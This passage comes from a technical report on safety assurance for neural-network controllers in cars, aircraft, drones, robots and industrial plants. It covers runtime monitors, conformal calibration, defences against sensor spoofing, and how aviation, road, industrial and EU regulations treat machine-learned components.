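The filter also acted earlier than necessary near the floor. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger filter would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control. Fourteen tests are too few to establish a low failure rate, so confidence in the filter must come mainly from the proof. The small g-force violations show that the proof depends on the accuracy of its model.

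### Braking for the wrong obstacle

Needless interventions were the main problem in the simulated driving tests in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026). A large neural network called TransFuser++ drives the car, and a separate program checks lidar data for obstacles with a conventional geometric method. The method is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. A low obstacle has to be close before detection is certain, which limits the car's safe speed. If the guarantee covers an obstacle only within 40 metres, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can safely go no faster than 20 metres per second, and any delay lowers that limit.

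The researchers made the network behave as if an obstacle weren't there and ran each test ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| With lidar monitor | 0 | 1 |
| With lidar monitor and lane information | 0 | 7 |

The basic monitor prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car in nine of the ten runs in which the obstacle was not in its way. When the monitor had lane information, the car usually eased off the accelerator instead of braking to a halt. The car took about 15 seconds on the routes it completed, compared with 10.5 seconds for the unmonitored network.

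The monitor takes its lane information from the network itself, which safety engineers normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if lane detection doesn't depend on obstacle detection, because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But the monitor may fail to brake if the network both misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane. In these tests, one network produced both outputs, so a single unfamiliar scene might cause both errors.

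They also tried sending the monitor's findings to the driving software so it could plan a new route before the monitor had to brake. In a different simulator, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. The tests covered only stationary obstacles and assumed that no sensor failed.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. It scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms.

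*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an early demonstration by Collins Aerospace on a Boeing aircraft-taxiing system. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and three monitors checked this against their own estimates. One used GPS, another used conventional image processing to find the line, and the third used accelerometers when the others were unavailable. The system relied on the monitor whose estimate had the highest confidence, then commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. A separate detector checked whether the images resembled the training data, and the system used the result to help determine when the aircraft could resume after an intervention.

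Slowing down was meant to prevent needless stops on the runway. It shortened the stopping distance and gave both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. To test the system, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. In the presentation, the team doesn't report how many trials it ran or how often the monitors intervened unnecessarily, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

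Cofer also asks whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because GPS gives the aircraft's position without a camera. A monitor for missed pedestrians would need its own way to recognise pedestrians, which is the problem engineers used a network to solve. The lidar program partly avoids this by detecting any solid object without identifying it, but that is also why it stopped for harmless ones.

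*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, sets each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the abnormal data, then measures the share of normal data that triggers a false alarm. A perfect detector would score 0%, and one that can't tell normal data from abnormal would score about 95%.

Even a low false alarm rate can be too high for a system that runs continuously. At 20 images a second, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 normal images would raise 72 false alarms an hour. Requiring five alarms in a row would remove many of them, but a car moving at 20 metres a second would travel 5 metres over those five images. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes the same trade-off between fewer false alarms and faster detection.

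*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can also make a system less safe, because operators learn to ignore real ones. The study tested a new signal for unfamiliar behaviour and found no added benefit under strict conditions. A less careful pilot test would have shown an improvement more than ten times as large on one measure, which is a reason to be sceptical of small reported gains.

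### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a proved limit. In robotics, the usual procedure is:

1. Record n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Note the highest score in each run.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at score number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

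For 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new successful run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, it has a 5% chance of being among the top five, and so above the threshold. The new run therefore stays at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 95%. This is the method's coverage guarantee, and it holds for any scoring method, even a useless one.

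The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that runs on real robots often don't, because parts wear, sensors drift and operators change their habits. A new task can also break the assumption. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates its monitor without data from the tasks it will later be used on, and its only support for doing so is that scores on successful runs looked similar across tasks. The assumption fails completely under attack, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them at random from normal use.

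Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms. FIPER, the monitor described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), is calibrated only on successful runs, so the calibration doesn't limit how many failures it misses. A low false-alarm rate also requires a lot of data. With α = 0.001, the method needs at least 999 successful runs, because with fewer, the threshold would have to be higher than any score from those runs.

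### Do robot failure monitors work?

An audit suggests that some monitors' scores depend more on how researchers test them than on what the monitors detect. In many robot tests, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit. An alarm based only on elapsed time will therefore seem to predict failure well.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared FIPER with a clock that received no sensor data. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. These are the results for PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place:

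| | FIPER | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that triggered an alarm | 98.3% | 100% |
| Successful runs without an alarm | 44.1% | 94.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71.2% | 97.1% |

FIPER raised a false alarm in about 56% of successful runs. The thresholds in this comparison were at the 90th to 99th percentiles of the calibration scores, so an engineer might have expected a false-alarm rate of no more than about 10%. The test runs may have differed from the calibration runs, or each run may have had many chances to cross a threshold that changes during the run.

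The clock isn't a useful monitor because its alarm often comes too late to help. On a measure that scores late alarms lower, it never did significantly better than FIPER and did clearly worse on two tasks. But FIPER gave little early warning on PushT either. Among runs still in progress a quarter of the way to the time limit, its balanced accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new episodes with GR00T N1.7, one of the robot policies in the LIBERO tests. Changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%. They conclude that no one has yet shown whether these monitors warn early enough to be useful, or whether acting on their alarms would prevent failures.

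### Correcting commands with a second network

The 2026 drone study by Salehi and Pattabiraman replaces the simple monitor with another neural network. Their system, ASGARD, protects against an attacker who changes the controller's commands after the controller produces them. The monitor receives each command, a summary of the drone's recent motion and a prediction of its next state. It outputs a corrected command, ideally the one the controller originally gave.

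In simulation, the monitor made a large difference. The table compares ASGARD with the unprotected controller described earlier.

| Corrupted commands | Controller | Missions completed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four (average) | Unprotected | 40% | 47% |
| One of four (average) | ASGARD | 95% | 0% |
| All four | Unprotected | 0% | 100% |
| All four | ASGARD | 67% | 10% |

It performed worse on kinds of corruption absent from its training. When a version trained only on corrupted pitch commands flew missions with a different command corrupted, it completed 60–91% of them and crashed in 5–12% of them.

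Unlike Simplex, ASGARD uses a monitor that learns to restore the controller's intended command, so it would probably pass on a dangerous command that the controller chose. Nobody has proved a limit on the monitor's errors, and Salehi and Pattabiraman do not report how often it changes correct commands. They also leave attacks on the sensors out of scope.

### When the monitor gets the same false readings

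A monitor can approve a dangerous command if its sensor readings are wrong. If a car's only distance sensor reads 60 metres when the obstacle is 30 metres away, the switch in the braking example will let the network accelerate. The lane departure warning in Sato and colleagues' Toyota stayed silent for a similar reason.

Tan and colleagues measured this effect on a real drone that had to stay inside a square 6 metres across. With an ordinary barrier-function filter and falsified position data, the drone left the square in three of four tests. The filter solved its optimisation problem correctly each time, but it used the false position.

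Their remedy uses two copies of each position and velocity reading and assumes that at most one of the eight readings is false. A program compares recent readings with the drone's equations of motion to find every state that could explain them if one reading were wrong. The filter then chooses the command closest to the controller's that is safe for all of those states. In the earlier one-line example, suppose one sensor puts the drone at x = 1 and another at x = 2.5, and the program can't rule out either. The outward speed limit is 4 metres a second at x = 1 and 1 metre a second at x = 2.5, so the filter allows at most 1 metre a second.

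With this change, the drone returned to the square and stayed there in all three tests that it had previously failed, although in one it stayed unnecessarily far from one side. In these flights, the second set of readings was a copy of the first, with false data added to one of the two. The tests therefore show that the calculation works, but not how well it would work with two real sensors, whose readings would always differ slightly. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to systems described by nonlinear equations.

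Duplicate sensors help only if they don't fail together. Suppose each of two sensors is wrong once in 1,000 readings. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about once in a million readings. If a tenth of the errors have a cause that affects both, such as fog, both are wrong about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Identical copies of a program can also fail together, because they share the same faults. *GURU* (2026) notes that this is the main concern in nuclear plants, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

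GPS is a good check on a camera because bad light doesn't affect it. The lidar monitor in Bansal and colleagues' car is only partly independent of the network it checks, TransFuser++. The two run different programs, but both use lidar data, so a lidar fault could cause errors in both.

*Physical AI* recommends monitoring the filter's own assumptions too, for example by checking that readings are recent and that the plant moves as its equations predict. If a check fails, the system needs a safe response that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor. A car can usually brake to a stop with little information about its surroundings, although stopping on a motorway is dangerous. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its backup needs working sensors.

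## What evidence do regulators and standards ask for?

After testing a neural network controller, proving some of its properties and adding a monitor, a manufacturer still has to persuade a regulator to approve it. Most certification rules were written for software that engineers code line by line. Regulators and industry groups are now writing rules for machine-learned software, but in aviation these don't yet cover the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

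### Why the usual evidence does not fit

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), requires more evidence when a failure could do more harm. The failure rates below are the usual targets for airliners.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | What tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | Every condition that affects a decision |
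| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Every branch |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Every line |
| D | Minor | No figure | No code coverage |

Engineers also have to trace requirements to the code, but they can't do this for a network because no weight corresponds to a requirement. Test coverage is useful in a conventional program because a branch that no test has run may contain behaviour nobody asked for. A network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and compares with zero, and a single input runs all of it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that one test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. Any unwanted behaviour is in the weights, which every test uses, so coverage doesn't reveal it. Slides by Collins Aerospace (2023) add that full coverage can't reveal a missing requirement or a gap in the training data.

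### Europe: evidence about the learning process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on "learning assurance", which means showing that engineers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the network works well enough on new inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a manufacturer must define the network's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to operate) and show that the data cover it. The manufacturer must then test the network on separate data, check how well it resists small input changes, and show that converting it to run on the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour.

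EASA also wants a numerical bound on how much worse the network could do in use than in tests. A simple version from statistics applies to a finished network tested on n independent inputs drawn from the conditions of use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If a network gives a wrong output on 1% of 10,000 test inputs, and δ is 0.05, the true rate is at most 1% + 1.2% = 2.2%. A wrong output may not cause a failure, but 2.2% is still far higher than the rates in the table.

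This is partly why EASA's initial policy excludes learned components at levels A and B. The policy also accepts only networks trained offline on labelled examples. An ACAS Xu network meets the second condition because it learned from a table of scores, but it may fail the first because collision-avoidance software on airliners is normally level B. The InnoCube satellite's controller would fail the second condition because it was trained by reinforcement learning.

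In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a person may be absent altogether (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. EASA is developing binding rules separately. It made its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them, according to its paper for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on that proposal closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

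Until then, EASA handles applications case by case. Manufacturers also have to choose their own methods, because no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods would meet EASA's objectives (*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, 2026).

Formal proof is one candidate form of evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied it in a joint project, ForMuLA, which reported in 2023. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. They examined properties such as whether small input changes could shift the estimate too far, and whether signs of greater wear could make the network predict a longer life. A verifier can check both as conditions on inputs and outputs. This network is easier to verify than a controller because there is no control loop to analyse.

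### The United States: evidence from individual projects

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual projects and expects general standards to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, under which manufacturers use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and begin with functions that can do little harm. The first approvals will cover only networks that stop learning before installation.

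In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed what it wants to know about the finished network:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- what it does inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error, and how confident the manufacturer can be in that figure
- how much the output changes when an input changes
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The fourth item is the sensitivity that a Lipschitz constant bounds, so a verifier could supply some of this evidence directly.

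People in the field disagree about how much assurance methods have to change. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of these systems cannot rely on traditional aviation methods. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker named Ford, describing Collins Aerospace's work with the FAA, argues that assurance doesn't need reinventing, because engineers verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however they built it. This argument works well for a function whose worst failure is minor, but it is much weaker at level A, where nobody can run enough tests to judge the behaviour and engineers also rely on inspecting the design.

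### The joint aviation standard

The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a standard that both regulators could accept, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They formed a joint committee in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examined whether existing standards suited machine learning.

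The standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026, while the committee was working through about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

The first version will cover only networks trained offline on labelled examples, at levels C and D. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027. The draft also leaves out information security, so it doesn't cover an attacker who alters the network's inputs. EUROCAE plans a separate report on information security.

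Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins Aerospace, report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes how engineers develop a network over the finished network itself. The concern is reasonable because a team can document its data and training perfectly and still produce a network with a region of inputs where its outputs are unsafe. But measurements of the finished network can miss that region too, and the data records may show that nobody collected examples there. A proof about the finished network could establish whether such a region exists, but only where engineers can write the specification, which is one reason to want evidence about both the development process and the finished network.

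### Certifying the monitor instead

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance, covers arrangements like Simplex. Engineers must assure the monitor, the switch and the backup to the level that the hazard requires, but they can assure the complex controller, in this case the neural network, to a lower level. ASTM International first published the standard in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it in 2021 to aircraft in general.

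Relying on a monitor and backup for safety could get around the exclusion of levels A and B, because neither component uses machine learning. This works only if engineers can make both simpler than the network, which may be impossible for a task such as spotting pedestrians. The standard is not a regulation, so a manufacturer still has to persuade the regulator that its monitor is good enough.

### Road vehicles

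ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a step short of a full international standard. It adds to two earlier standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough. A network's misreading of an unusual road usually falls under ISO 21448, because nothing in the network has broken.

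ISO/PAS 8800 mainly calls for a structured safety argument. The manufacturer starts with a claim, such as that the network won't cause unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. It divides this into smaller claims, such as those about the data, the error rate and the monitor, and supports each with evidence. The argument can combine tests, proofs and monitors, and it makes the assumptions visible. But no calculation will reveal a missing claim, so a reviewer has to notice it.

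UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, applies to the behaviour of the whole car. The car must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety documentation and has the car tested on a track and on roads. The original 2020 text also defines when a car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. If the car is closing at v metres a second, it must avoid the collision whenever the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

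v/(2 × 6) + 0.35.

The formula assumes a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that gives a time of 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

Engineers could use this condition as a specification for a network that receives distances and speeds, and try to prove that the network meets it. They can't do the same for the camera network that has to detect the other vehicle, so approval of that part has to rely on tests and the manufacturer's safety argument.

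The original regulation limited such systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance, where the driver stays responsible. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving in general. The draft combines a safety argument with audits, tests and reports from cars in use.

### Industrial plants

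IEC 61511 governs the safety systems that shut down a chemical plant or refinery when something goes wrong. According to Fink and colleagues, it doesn't cover the use of neural networks in these systems. A plant can still use a network for ordinary control, because engineers normally keep the shutdown system separate. In Fink and colleagues' example, a temperature should settle around 30 °C and must never exceed 60 °C. A network could regulate the heating to hold the temperature near 30 °C, with a conventional switch to cut the heating, provided the switch acts early enough for the temperature to stop rising before it reaches 60 °C.

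The failure targets here are loose enough to check by testing. A shutdown function at the standard's second safety level may fail at most 1 in 100 times that the plant needs it. By the 3/n rule, about 300 failure-free trials would support that figure, if they matched real emergencies. The lack of any accepted way to develop and check a neural network is therefore a bigger obstacle than the size of the target.

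Fink and colleagues cite three standards that do address neural networks, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469, all of which recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They describe a workflow in which a safety engineer first sets a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer then turns it into limits on the plant, and a specialist writes those limits in a form that a verifier can check.

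### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model err. But the Act sets no perturbation bound or failure rate, and leaves such details to technical standards.

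The duties apply directly to a network that acts as a safety component in an electricity supply. In the Act as adopted in 2024, they also apply directly to many products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 2 exempts cars and aircraft from most of the Act. Instead, Articles 107 to 109 require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under vehicle and aviation law. EASA made its November 2025 proposal in response to this.

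The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, has postponed the high-risk duties. For the uses that the Act itself lists, including electricity supply, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The new dates do not by themselves make Article 15 apply to carmakers or aircraft manufacturers, whose duties depend on the rules for their sectors.

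### How the kinds of evidence compare

Nearly every regime includes testing, but none treats it as enough for the most dangerous functions. The guidance recommends or explores formal proof but does not require it, though the results of such proofs might suggest a larger role. Regulators have reasons for caution, and Newcomb and Ochoa found that formal proof methods still scale poorly and have had little validation in the real world.

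In aviation, a supplement to DO-178C has allowed engineers since 2011 to replace some tests of conventional software with proofs. If they rely on a tool's answer without checking it, they must also show that the tool is trustworthy. A neural network verifier that produces a proof engineers can check separately would therefore be easier to accept than one that only reports "safe".

When nobody can fully verify a network, runtime protection is currently the clearest way to satisfy regulators and standards, because most of the evidence can then be about conventional components. Whatever the approach, developers need a structured argument for why the tests, proofs and monitors together are enough.

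### What regulators have approved

The best-documented case in aviation is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, its training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, which records how the company can show that the function meets the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report that the FAA has approved the finished product.

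The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. DO-178C requires neither code coverage nor tracing down to the source code at that level, so the project avoided the two requirements that networks can't meaningfully satisfy. The project is a useful precedent for advisory functions but provides little support for letting a network fly the aircraft.

In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists guidance, a rule proposal and research among the agency's recent work, but no approved product.

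Road regulators have gone further, but they approve whole vehicles or services. In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157. The system combines cameras with radar and lidar and has backup steering and brakes, so the approval is weak evidence about any single network in it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal agency approves a driving system before it is used. Waymo's driverless taxis in California operate under permits from the state's motor vehicle department and public utilities commission.
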